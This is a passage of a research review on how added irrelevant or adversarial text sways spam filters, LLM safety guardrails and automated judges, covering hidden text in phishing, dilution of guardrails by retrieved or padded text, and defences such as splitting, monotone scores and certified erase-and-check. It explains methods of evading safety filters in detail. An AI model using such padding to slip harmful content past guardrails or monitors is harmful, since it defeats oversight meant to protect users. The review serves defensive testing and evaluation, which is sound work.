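The effect of random words on an additive filter depends on the mail used to train it, which determines the words' weights. Random words backfired in Lowd and Meek's test. Their explanation, which they credit to Graham-Cumming, is that many spammers were already adding random words by 2004, so a filter trained on recent spam would have learned to associate unusual dictionary words with spam. The evidence that random words work comes from one short message and one filter, and at least 200 words were needed. The evidence for chosen words is much stronger, since they worked on both of Lowd and Meek's filters and far fewer were needed.

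*Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) still described the effectiveness of random words as a matter of "some controversy". It also showed why a message that gets past a Bayesian filter may still not be delivered. SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, adds up points from many kinds of evidence and labels a message as spam at 5 points. Its Bayesian part can contribute between −2.6 and 3.5 points, but some messages in the paper's test got more than 10 points for a single link on a block list. Even if added words lowered the Bayesian score to its minimum, such a message would still have over 7 points.

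Added words can also harm a filter through later training. If users report the altered messages as spam, the filter raises the weights of the added words and may start to block legitimate mail that contains them. Graham-Cumming describes experiments by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which common words added to spam had this effect. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

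### Hidden text in current email

A spammer can format a thousand added words so that the email program doesn't display them, since most readers would find them suspicious. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, examined 386 phishing emails that users had reported to Signal Spam, a French organisation, in 2024. They found invisible meaningful text in 59 of them (15.3%), including news articles, Wikipedia passages and the text of ordinary transaction emails. They found long invisible strings of random characters in 58 (15.1%). The two techniques often occurred together, so about a quarter of the emails had at least one of them.

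These figures show that hidden text is common in phishing emails that people report. They don't show how common it is in all phishing emails, because those that a filter rejected before delivery are unlikely to be in the sample.

Dalmiere and colleagues suspect that the meaningful hidden text is meant to mislead machine-learning filters, but they found no clear evidence that it works. They ran all 386 emails through SpamAssassin and compared the scores, allowing for the other techniques in each email. Neither kind of hidden text had a statistically significant link with the score. Estimated scores were higher with hidden text, which would make detection easier, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction. Emails with hidden text may also differ from the others in ways the comparison did not account for. A more direct test would be to remove the hidden text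 from the same emails and score them again. A filter that relies more on machine learning might also give a different result.

*Too salty to handle*, the most detailed recent report from a security team, draws on Cisco Talos' monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. Talos calls the practice hidden text salting, and an earlier Talos post reports that it increased in the second half of 2024. Some salting, such as putting invisible characters between the letters of a brand name, is not added text in the sense used here, because it breaks up the original text rather than outweighing it. But Talos also found whole hidden paragraphs unrelated to the visible message.

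Talos searched about a month of email from the summer of 2025 for formatting that can hide content and found it far more often in spam than in legitimate messages. Talos gives no percentages, and the search also picked up hidden tracking images and layouts for different screen sizes. Customers had reclassified these messages, so they aren't a random sample of mail.

Talos has only individual examples of hidden text affecting filters, and it calls this question "underexplored". In one English phishing email, hidden French words misled Microsoft's language detection, which could matter if later checks depend on the language. When Talos gave the source code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and asked about the email's intent, a short hidden addition changed the answer from "neutral" to "positive". This shows that hidden text can affect a filter that passes a message's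 source code straight to a small model, but not how often this happens in practice. Talos is part of Cisco, which sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but is also one of the few organisations that can observe these messages at scale.

### Neural spam filters

Neural filters usually account for word order, so the placement of added text can matter again. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six neural filters on public email collections, including an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and two transformers. One of their attacks adds a legitimate sentence to a spam message. They choose the sentence by scoring each word separately with an LSTM filter and adding up the spam scores.

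This way of choosing assumes that a neural filter adds up the separate effects of individual words. In an LSTM or a transformer, a word's effect also depends on its position and the words around it, so the sum only roughly predicts which sentence will mislead the filter most. Placement should also matter more for the plain LSTM, which passes on only its final state, than for the convolutional network, which uses max-pooling.

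Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested publicly available models and products that people use to filter text messages. They sent messages from a new SIM card so that the sender's history couldn't influence the result. Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam, and all were vulnerable to manipulated messages. The manipulations included changes to individual characters, so the result is evidence that the filters are fragile in general, but it doesn't measure the effect of added sentences.

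Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to detect spam in text messages. It classified 98.75% of the ordinary test messages correctly. They then altered a handful of spam messages in three steps, by replacing characters, adding spaces and finally appending a short polite phrase. None of these changes switched the filter's classification of a message from spam to legitimate. The filter also detected one spam message it had originally missed after the characters were changed.

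A generic closing phrase didn't get these messages past the filter, but that doesn't establish that DistilBERT resists added text in general. Even if none of ten messages flipped, the true flip rate could still be about one in four. The phrase was also only a few words long, and nobody had chosen it for its effect on this filter. It was added after the other two changes, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Hummel and colleagues present the experiment as a limited exercise and suggest testing more messages and counting the flips. To measure the effect of added text, such a test would also have to add it to otherwise unaltered spam and compare random sentences with ones that the filter scores as legitimate.

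## Safety filters and automated judges given irrelevant documents

Services built on language models use classifiers called guardrails to label a user's request, or the model's reply, as safe or unsafe. Most current guardrails are language models, and their input often contains text that is irrelevant to the correct label. For example, when a service looks up documents to help answer a question, the guardrail may receive those documents along with the question. In tests, adding a few Wikipedia passages changed about a tenth of the guardrails' labels. With tens of thousands of words of neutral text added, guardrails missed most of the harmful content.

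### Wikipedia documents in a guardrail's input

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters and are trained specifically as guardrails. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general models prompted to do the same job.

The test imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents related to a query and the service puts them in the model's prompt. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, they used a keyword search to pick five passages from about 28 million Wikipedia passages and put them before the query (the one-end setting). Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, so five total roughly 800 words or more. With a 20-word query, the added text would make up about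 98% of the message.

An input guardrail labels the query, and an output guardrail labels the reply. To test the output guardrails, She and colleagues had eight language models write 54,179 replies. Each guardrail labeled every reply twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents.

The main measure is again the flip rate, or the share of labels that change. It requires no correct labels, but sorting the flips by whether they helped or hurt does:

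```
negative flip  =  right without the documents, wrong with them
positive flip  =  wrong without the documents, right with them
```

| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range over the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips that were negative | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

All the queries were harmful, so a negative flip by an input guardrail means it missed a query it had previously caught. For output guardrails, a negative flip can also be a false alarm. She et al. emphasise the misses, but 46.5% of the 200 output flips they checked went from safe to unsafe. Only 36.5% of the 200 were positive, so at least 10% of them must have been new false alarms.

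A guardrail's stability on inputs was a poor predictor of its stability on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guardrail on inputs and the least stable on outputs. Llama Guard 4 changed its judgments most often on inputs but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs.

### One document or ten, relevant or random

A single document caused most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, the least stable output guardrail, had a flip rate of 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. The other output guardrails' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points as documents were added. For most input guardrails, the flip rate also changed little after the first document.

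More documents could still make the flips more harmful. About half of Llama Guard 3's flips on harmful queries were negative with one document, compared with 75.1% with ten. For Llama Guard 4, the negative share rose from 55.1% to 94.7%.

She and colleagues then replaced the retrieved documents with five random Wikipedia passages, repeating the test with five different sets for each query. Three of the input guardrails flipped less often than with relevant documents, but Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 flipped more often. For four of the five output guardrails, random documents lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Relevant documents therefore caused somewhat more flips in most cases, but most of the flips did not depend on relevance.

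In the main test, a search for documents related to a harmful query may return an article on a sensitive subject, which a guardrail could reasonably treat as informative. The random condition also addresses this objection, because random passages are much less likely to cover such a subject. A second search system, which compares meanings instead of keywords, lowered the input flip rates, but many flips remained.

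### Harmless queries and the shift toward "safe"

The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that look dangerous, taken from two benchmarks that measure excessive caution. Adding the documents flipped about 14% of the input guardrails' labels. Most of these flips corrected false alarms, and only 33% made a correct label wrong.

A single shift toward "safe" would explain the results for both harmful and harmless queries. Suppose a guardrail labels anything with a score above 0.5 as unsafe, and the documents lower every score by 0.1. A query that scored 0.55 without the documents is now labelled safe, which is wrong if the query is harmful and right if it is harmless. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedia-style text with safe content, or may become less certain when the input is more complicated and default to "safe". The experiments don't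 distinguish between these explanations.

These effects would probably differ in size in ordinary traffic. Most real queries are harmless and unlikely to be mistaken for harmful, so their scores should be further from the threshold.

### More reasoning and clearer instructions

Two general remedies helped little. The first was to let the GPT-oss models reason at length before answering. In about 20% of cases, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before giving a label, so She and colleagues report results only for GPT-oss-120B. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. A smaller share of its input flips was negative, but it still missed more harmful queries with documents than without them.

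The second remedy was a prompt that told the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. But it raised the negative share for four input guardrails, so a lower flip rate did not necessarily mean safer decisions.

### Comparison with the 2020 experiment

The random passages are the same kind of text that Maini and colleagues added, but the effect was much smaller. A classifier that guessed between two equally common labels would flip about half of its judgments. The guardrails flipped about a tenth of theirs when given retrieved documents, even though added text probably made up a larger share of the input than in the 2020 training experiment, where it made up two thirds.

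The likely cause is also different. The plain BiLSTM failed when the relevant text was far from the ends of the input, but in the guardrail test the query came after the documents, close to where the model produced its label. Distance also doesn't explain why the first document had a much larger effect than the next nine. A learned association between certain kinds of context and certain labels would better explain these results.

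The comparison has limits. The guardrails are much larger, were extensively pretrained, and were tested only with irrelevant text at one end of the input. Nobody has tested them on the 2020 inputs. Also, a flip rate measures how often verdicts change, which is different from a loss of accuracy.

### When the added text is much longer

The effect is no longer small when neutral text takes up nearly the whole of a very long input. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short labeled texts from 17 safety benchmarks among Wikipedia passages, at five positions from the start to the end. They first removed any passage that one of several guardrails had labeled unsafe. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, some of which were strict and loose versions of the same model. These are the averages over all 15:

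| Length of the input | Harmful texts labeled unsafe | Harmless texts labeled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 73% | 87% |
| 1,024 words | 61% | 87% |
| 4,096 words | 44% | 86% |
| 16,384 words | 31% | 87% |
| 32,768 words | 23% | 88% |

Most of the errors were again inputs wrongly judged "safe". Part of the decline came from unusable answers, which the researchers counted as wrong. Four of the configurations gave such answers to between 6.5% and 39.7% of the longest inputs.

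Chen and colleagues also filled inputs with repeated copies of the harmful text, to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection fell by 17.9 points between the shortest and longest of these inputs, compared with 50.9 points with neutral filler. They conclude that dilution matters more than length. The comparison may overstate the difference, since repeating the harmful text also gives the guardrail many more chances to detect it.

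Measurements inside six of the guardrails also support dilution. As inputs grew 128 times longer, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and the model's score for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell with it. Limiting the guardrails to the harmful part of an input raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Limiting them to an equal amount of neutral text lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening alone doesn't explain the gain.

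This makes the contrast with 2020 less sharp. Large guardrails handle a few hundred irrelevant words far better than the plain BiLSTM did, but enough neutral text can still make them fail. The dilution resembles what happens in mean-pooling and attention more than the plain BiLSTM's failure to learn from the middle of an input.

### Short irrelevant notes

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant context barely affected most safety judges. A safety judge does the same job as a guardrail, but researchers and companies typically use it to evaluate other models rather than to screen live traffic. They tested 13 models, three of them built specifically for safety.

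The added text was a short note, placed after the user's request, that explained a slang term, a regional expression or a recent event. In the irrelevant condition, the researchers shuffled the notes so that each request came with one written for a different request. The judges' F1 scores hardly changed on either dataset, one with 194 English prompts and the other with 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

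But many individual labels changed even though the F1 scores were fairly steady. On the multilingual prompts, judges kept the same label for just over 70% of prompts when given notes, relevant or irrelevant. Labels changed about twice as often on the English prompts, which the researchers had written around terms newer than the models' training data. These figures combine both kinds of note, so they don't show how often irrelevant notes alone changed a label.

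### Metadata in the safety policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then labeled the agent's behaviour. They added irrelevant material to the policy instead of the record, including version numbers, audit times and notes from a review committee. None of it changed what the policy allowed.

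They also ran identical prompts three times, and the judges sometimes changed their labels even though the temperature was zero, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. The flip rates and the last two columns come from 200 agent records per judge, but the rerun figures mostly come from a somewhat different set.

| Judge | Flip rate with metadata | Changes between identical runs | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe |
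|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 6.8% | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 1.1% | 3 | 2 |

Much of the raw effect could therefore be noise. DeepSeek's verdicts flipped no more often than they changed between identical runs. The direction of the flips is better evidence that the metadata had some influence, because 35 of the 43 were toward "unsafe" and the imbalance was statistically significant for three of the four judges. Weng and colleagues suggest that formal headers make a policy seem stricter.

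She and colleagues do not report rerunning identical inputs, so some of their flips may also have been noise. Noise alone would not explain why documents pushed labels toward "safe" for both harmful and harmless queries.

### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree partly because the amount of added text differed. Alloula and colleagues added a few sentences, She and colleagues added hundreds of words, and Chen and colleagues added up to tens of thousands. Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because the note test and the Wikipedia document test both included Llama Guard 4 and GPT-oss-20B.

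Where irrelevant text is added also affects how a model interprets it. An encyclopaedia passage in a user's message moved labels toward "safe", possibly because it made the message look like an ordinary request for information. Labels moved toward "unsafe" when a version number was added to the policy, which may have made the policy look official.

The third reason is that flip rate and accuracy measure different things. If, out of 100 labels, added text makes 10 right ones wrong and 10 wrong ones right, the flip rate is 20% but accuracy stays the same. In a task with more than two labels, a judge can also switch from one wrong label to another, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy.

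In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models that accept both text and images to label how a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was used in a sentence. They gave the models four possible labels and told them to ignore any image. Adding an image of the phrase's meaning in that sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding an image of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 11.6%.

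Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. When the matching and misleading images led to different labels, only 37% of the changes were toward the meaning the misleading image showed. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of an image mattered more than its content. The task had nothing to do with safety, but the results show that average agreement alone can hide this kind of instability.

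### Irrelevant sentences in search results

Automated judges can also change their ratings too little when irrelevant text is added. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted random sentences into passages that answered a search query, then tested three kinds of system on the results: retrievers, which search a whole collection; rerankers, which reorder a list of about 100 candidates; and language-model judges, which score a passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The table shows how often a passage still did well with one sentence inserted.

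| System and measure | Sentence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrievers, passage in the top five | 33% to 66% | 49% to 78% | 54% to 84% |
| Four rerankers, passage in the top five | 42% to 74% | 77% to 85% | 88% to 97% |
| GPT-4o, score of 3 | 53.2% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, score of 3 | 22.6% | 25.1% | 17.6% |

An inserted sentence may change the correct label, in which case it is not added text in the strict sense used here. A passage that still answers the query deserves a good score, but perhaps not a perfect one. GPT-4o scored more than 94% of altered passages 2 or higher at every position, but that share is therefore weaker evidence of error than the share it scored 3. The original passages were the ones each model had rated highest, so GPT-4o evidently lowered many scores, usually by one point.

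More irrelevant text did not reliably lower the judges' scores. With two random sentences at the start, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 55.7% of passages, slightly more than with one. Length may be part of the reason, since *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language-model judges tended to mark down short passages even when a rewrite preserved their meaning.

The retrievers and rerankers were more predictable. A second irrelevant sentence lowered their rankings, and an insertion at the start lowered them more than one at the end. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant in any of the three kinds of system.

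The content of the sentence mattered less than one would hope. In a separate comparison with sentences of matched length, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 63.1% of passages with a random sentence and 41.4% of those with a potentially hateful one. Tamber and Lin also found, however, that query words inserted into unrelated passages almost never misled GPT-4o, though they misled many retrievers and rerankers.

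### What this means for deployed systems

Irrelevant text can make a guardrail fail even when no attacker added it. In the test by She and colleagues, an ordinary search system supplied the documents, as it would in a working service. The same guardrail could therefore label the same request differently after an update to the document collection.

Whether added text causes more misses or more false alarms also depends on the setting. If an operator sets a guardrail's threshold using bare queries, the guardrail may miss more harmful requests once retrieved documents are included. Adding version details to a judge's policy may cause more false alarms. A single overall error rate would not reveal either problem.

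Accuracy on short, clean inputs is a poor basis for choosing between guardrails. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two guardrails detected 86% and 84% of harmful texts in inputs of 256 words. At 32,768 words, the first detected 0.1% and the second 69%. Some of the first guardrail's drop came from unusable answers, but these also count as failures in a deployed system.

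## Tests and defences for deployed classifiers

A deployer can measure how added text affects a classifier without knowing how the classifier works. The test requires only labeled texts, sentences to add to them and a way to run the classifier. Several defences can limit the damage, but each reduces accuracy, takes more computing time or causes more false alarms, and most work against only some kinds of added text.

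### A test for added text

The deployer starts with a fixed set of original texts, say 500 from real traffic, with every label represented. The same texts go into every cell of the test, so differences between cells can't come from the texts themselves. The cells vary in three ways:

- The added text is either random or chosen. Random sentences should come from several sources, including the footers and notices that real inputs contain. To get chosen sentences cheaply, the deployer can run the classifier on a few thousand candidates and keep those that score highest for the wrong label. People should then check that they don't change the correct label.
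- The added text is one sentence, as long as the original text, or ten times as long. At least one length should exceed the model's input limit.
- The added text is at one end (before or after the original text), at both ends, or inserted in the middle.

This makes 24 cells and 12,000 runs, with "before" and "after" counted separately. Running the unaltered texts twice adds 1,000 runs and shows how often the classifier changes its label when the text is the same.

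Each cell needs an accuracy and a flip rate, broken down by correct label. Accuracy alone can hide flips that cancel out, and flip rate alone can mislead because a filter that calls everything harmless has a flip rate of zero. With 500 texts, a measured flip rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Where flips are common | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Unaltered texts, run twice | Noise, which sets the baseline for all other cells |
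| Random text before the original | Truncation that keeps the start, or a bias toward the start |
| Random text after the original | Recency bias, or truncation that keeps the end |
| Random text at both ends | Loss of the middle, or truncation that keeps both ends |
| Random text inserted in the middle | Truncation that removes half of the original, or trouble connecting its two halves |
| Random text anywhere, worse with length | Dilution |
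| One chosen sentence, at any placement | False evidence |
| Chosen text, at some placements only | Position bias, or training with distractors in a fixed place |

To distinguish truncation from bias, the deployer can check which tokens actually reached the model.

### Training with added text in varied positions

The most direct defence is to add irrelevant text to the training examples, varying its position, length and source, and leave the labels unchanged. In Wang and Bansal's reading-comprehension tests, only varied placement protected the system about equally well against text added at the start and at the end, without a large drop in performance in either case.

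In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) added good words, like those in Lowd and Meek's attacks, to half of the spam in the training data. Adding ten words per message raised a logistic regression filter's recall (the share of spam it caught) by 32% when the test spam contained 500 good words. But when they added 30 or more words per message, good words started to count as evidence of spam, probably because only spam had received them. Adding the same text to examples of every class removes that cue.

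Jorgensen and colleagues also warn that such training works only if later attacks use the same good words. The classifier's owner therefore has to keep collecting new attacks and retraining, and also has to pay for training on longer inputs.

### Splitting the input and taking the highest score

A filter can also divide a long input into pieces, score each one, and use the highest score for the whole input. Padding then can't dilute a harmful passage that lies within one piece. The pieces should overlap so that one of them contains the whole passage. For example, if 200-word pieces start every 100 words, any passage of up to 100 words fits within one piece, and a 2,000-word input produces 19 pieces.

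The cost is more false alarms, since every piece is another chance to make one. If each piece of a harmless text has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the pieces are independent, the rate for the whole text is:

```
false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ      (k = number of pieces)

k = 5      4.9%
k = 20    18.2%
k = 100   63.4%
```

Pieces of the same text are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower. It can't exceed 20% for 20 pieces. To guarantee an overall rate of at most 1%, the owner would have to cut the rate per piece to about 0.05%. This means raising the threshold, which makes the filter miss more harmful passages.

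Splitting the text also works only when one bad part is enough to determine the label, as with spam or abuse. The highest score of any piece is a poor indicator of whether a review is favourable overall. The classifier can also mislabel a piece taken out of context, such as a threat quoted in a police report.

### Multiple-instance learning for spam

Jorgensen and colleagues built splitting into the training of the filter. In multiple-instance learning, each message is a set of parts. Only the whole message has a label, and it counts as spam if at least one part is spam:

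```
P(legitimate) = P(part 1 legitimate) · P(part 2 legitimate) · …
P(spam)       = 1 − P(legitimate)
```

Because training fits the combined probability to the message's label, the filter learns to allow for the number of parts.

They tested four ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it into two halves. Another, split-term, sorts its words into three groups by whether they indicate spam, legitimate mail or neither. They used 36,674 messages in eleven chronological sets, training each filter on one set and testing it on the next. To half of the spam in the test sets, they added up to 500 words from a list of 1,000 good words. The table gives recall at a precision of 0.9, meaning 90% of the blocked messages were spam.

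| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Multiple-instance, two halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Multiple-instance, split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only half of the spam had added words, so a filter that caught all the unaltered spam and none of the altered spam would have a recall of about 0.5. Split-term lost little because the good words went into the group for legitimate mail and left the spam group unchanged. However, a precision of 0.9 is too low for most users, because one in ten blocked messages would be legitimate.

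Splitting a message in half is easy to defeat. Placing three good words before and after every six words of the spam lowered recall further, from 0.673 to 0.506. A long enough block of good words at the end also works, because it fills most of both halves. Rearranging the words doesn't affect split-term, which ignores their position.

A spammer who knows the filter's training data can do more damage. In another test, every spam message received all the good words that the filter used. Split-term's recall fell to 0.743, and logistic regression's to 0.057. Split-term was again the most resistant, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

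### Scores that can only rise

A monotone classifier's score can rise but never fall when someone adds text, so added text can't hide spam, no matter where the attacker puts it or what the attacker knows. A filter that adds up word weights becomes monotone if its owner sets all negative weights to zero. In the earlier example with invented weights, the spam about a prize would then keep its score of 4.8, above the threshold of 3, even with "agenda" and "minutes" added.

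Such a filter cannot use evidence that a message is harmless. Suppose a committee's email contains "prize", "today", "agenda" and "minutes". It scores 0.4 with the original weights, so it gets through. Without the negative weights it scores 3.2, and the filter blocks it.

Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much recall a nearly monotone filter loses by training logistic regression on spam-related words alone. Good words no longer affected the filter, but its recall was at most 0.723, compared with 0.986 for the ordinary version on unaltered mail. The filter isn't strictly monotone, because training can still give a negative weight to a word that is more common in spam. Its recall is only a rough guide to what a better monotone design could achieve.

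Monotone scores also let an attacker cause false alarms, for instance by adding spam words to someone else's legitimate message. They offer no protection when an attacker rewrites or misspells the original words instead of adding new ones.

### Certificates from checking shortened inputs

A certificate is a proof that no added text up to a given length can change the label. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) obtain one with erase-and-check. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the input and on shortened versions of it, and flags the input if the filter flags any of them. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d.

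One of these versions must be the original text, which leads to this guarantee:

```
if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α
for every added text α of up to d tokens
```

The filter can be any model, and the proof holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet. However, an attacker can still make a harmless text look harmful, and the proof doesn't cover harmful texts that the filter misses when nothing has been added.

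The number of checks depends heavily on where the added text may be. These are the counts for a 100-token input when each block of added text has at most 20 tokens:

| Added text covered | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| One block at the end | 20 |
| One block at each end | 440 |
| One block anywhere | 1,810 |
| Two blocks anywhere | About 1.3 million |
| 20 separate tokens anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

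Kumar and colleagues don't separately treat the case where text is added at both ends, but it is a special case of two added blocks. It needs relatively few checks, because the procedure only has to try every combination of a shortened start and a shortened end. Even so, covering 240 tokens on each side would take about 58,000 checks.

The tests used two filters. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, which had been trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. The guarantee means these rates also hold after any permitted addition, so they are the certified detection rates. When the procedure removed up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, it still labeled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

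Each extra check was another chance for Llama 2 to raise a false alarm, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened safe prompts, labeled 98.3% of safe prompts correctly with blocks of up to 30 tokens (two false alarms in 120). It took 0.3 seconds per prompt on a data-centre GPU. When the added tokens could be separate and anywhere in the prompt, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with two tokens to 28 seconds with six. The prompts averaged about 15 tokens, and the published examples of safe ones are plainly harmless, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. Longer and more ambiguous inputs would probably cause more false alarms.

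Variants of this defence that need less computation lose the guarantee. With no defence, an optimised 12-token suffix made the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt restored detection to over 90%, but a suffix designed against this variant might evade it more often.

### Certificates from random deletion

*RS-Del*, by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), obtains a certificate by deleting parts of the input at random. The method removes each word with a fixed probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. The most frequent label wins. Suppose the correct label wins a share μ of these votes on the original text, and an attacker then adds r words. In a share pʳ of the runs, all the added words disappear, and what remains is a random sample of the original text:

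```
share of votes with r added words ≥ pʳ · μ

the label can't change while pʳ · μ > 1/2
```

Even if the vote is unanimous (μ = 1), the deletion rate limits how much added text the certificate can cover:

| Deletion rate p | Most added words covered | Words left of a 240-word review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 24 |
| 95% | 13 | 12 |
| 99% | 68 | 2.4 |
| 99.7% | 230 | 0.7 |

The method would have to delete nearly every word of the review to cover as much Wikipedia text as in the 2020 training experiment. It is better suited to malware, where files are long and the units are bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy in RS-Del fell by only two to three points, but the median certificate covered 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a typical file.

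*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text classifiers with more than two labels. The certificates in the table cover any combination of added, deleted and replaced words, and hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with random deletion | Median words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
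| Spam | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Spam reaches the maximum for its deletion rate, probably because it is often recognisable from a tenth of its words. Film reviews lose more accuracy, and a single deleted "not" can reverse their meaning. Each input needs 1,000 runs for the label and 4,000 more for the certificate, although these runs use much shorter texts.

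Random deletion can also help against attacks that go beyond what the certificate covers. In tests with real attacks, it was more robust in 38 of 50 settings than an earlier certified method that masks words. The results were less consistent for attacks that add or delete words.

### Adversarial training of scoring models

Adversarial training uses attacks on the model as training examples. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They used a retriever, a reranker and a reward model, which scores a language model's replies so that training can favour the better ones.

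Two of the attacks add text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a web collection, and query injection adds the search query to an irrelevant passage. The other three search for small edits that raise the score of a bad text. One changes characters and words, one uses gradients to choose token replacements (HotFlip), and one uses a language model to suggest more natural replacements. Each search could try 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps.

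During training, the researchers penalised the model whenever an altered text scored higher than the unaltered one. A combined version of this training used several kinds of attack at once. The table gives attack success rates for medium-strength training, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | HotFlip training | Injection training | Combined |
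|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence injection, retriever | 31.2% | 30.2% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Sentence injection, reranker | 21.1% | 21.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Sentence injection, reward model | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| HotFlip, retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (18) | 100% (16) | 100% (24) |
| HotFlip, reranker | 98% (62) | 88% (178) | 100% (52) | 95% (151) |
| HotFlip, reward model | 95% (94) | 68% (258) | 92% (142) | 65% (272) |

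Injection training nearly eliminated successful sentence injections for the reranker and the reward model. HotFlip training hardly changed how often these injections succeeded for any of the three models. Injection training made the reward model somewhat more resistant to HotFlip but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to it. The combined training gave the broadest protection, but an extended search for an attack still usually succeeded, though it took more steps.

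The training didn't make the models noticeably worse at their ordinary work. The combined version raised average effectiveness from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and lowered it from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. The run that used the most compute, for the reranker, took about 40 hours on four data-centre GPUs.

In these success rates, a sentence injection counts as successful if it raises the score of a good text at all, but as a failure if it makes the score collapse, even though a collapse might change a classifier's label. A deployer who wants stable labels should penalise changes in both directions. Tamber and colleagues also combine the results for the start, middle and end, so the average could hide a weakness at one position.

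### What an attacker must control and know

The threat depends partly on how much of the input an attacker can write. A spammer writes the whole message and can put added text anywhere in it, including between the original words. Someone who edits a web page hoping a search system will retrieve it controls only that document and usually cannot choose its position in the input.

| Added text | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Defences that help |
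|---|---|---|---|
| Random text at one or both ends | The ends of the input | Nothing | Pooling, varied training, splitting |
| Harmless words between the original words | The whole message | Nothing | Monotone scores, certificates for a few words |
| Good words or a known trigger | Some part of the input | A list that works on similar filters | Split-term, monotone scores, training on the same list |
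| A written distractor | Some part of the input | The task, or the question asked | Training with varied distractors; splitting, if the distractor is in another piece |
| Text found by search | Some part of the input | The model's weights, or its answers to many tests | Certificates up to their length, monotone scores, adversarial training |

Monotone scores appear in several rows because their protection doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, but they stop only additions that hide spam or harmful content. Telling a guardrail to ignore retrieved documents isn't in the table because it didn't reliably reduce the number of harmful queries the guardrail missed.

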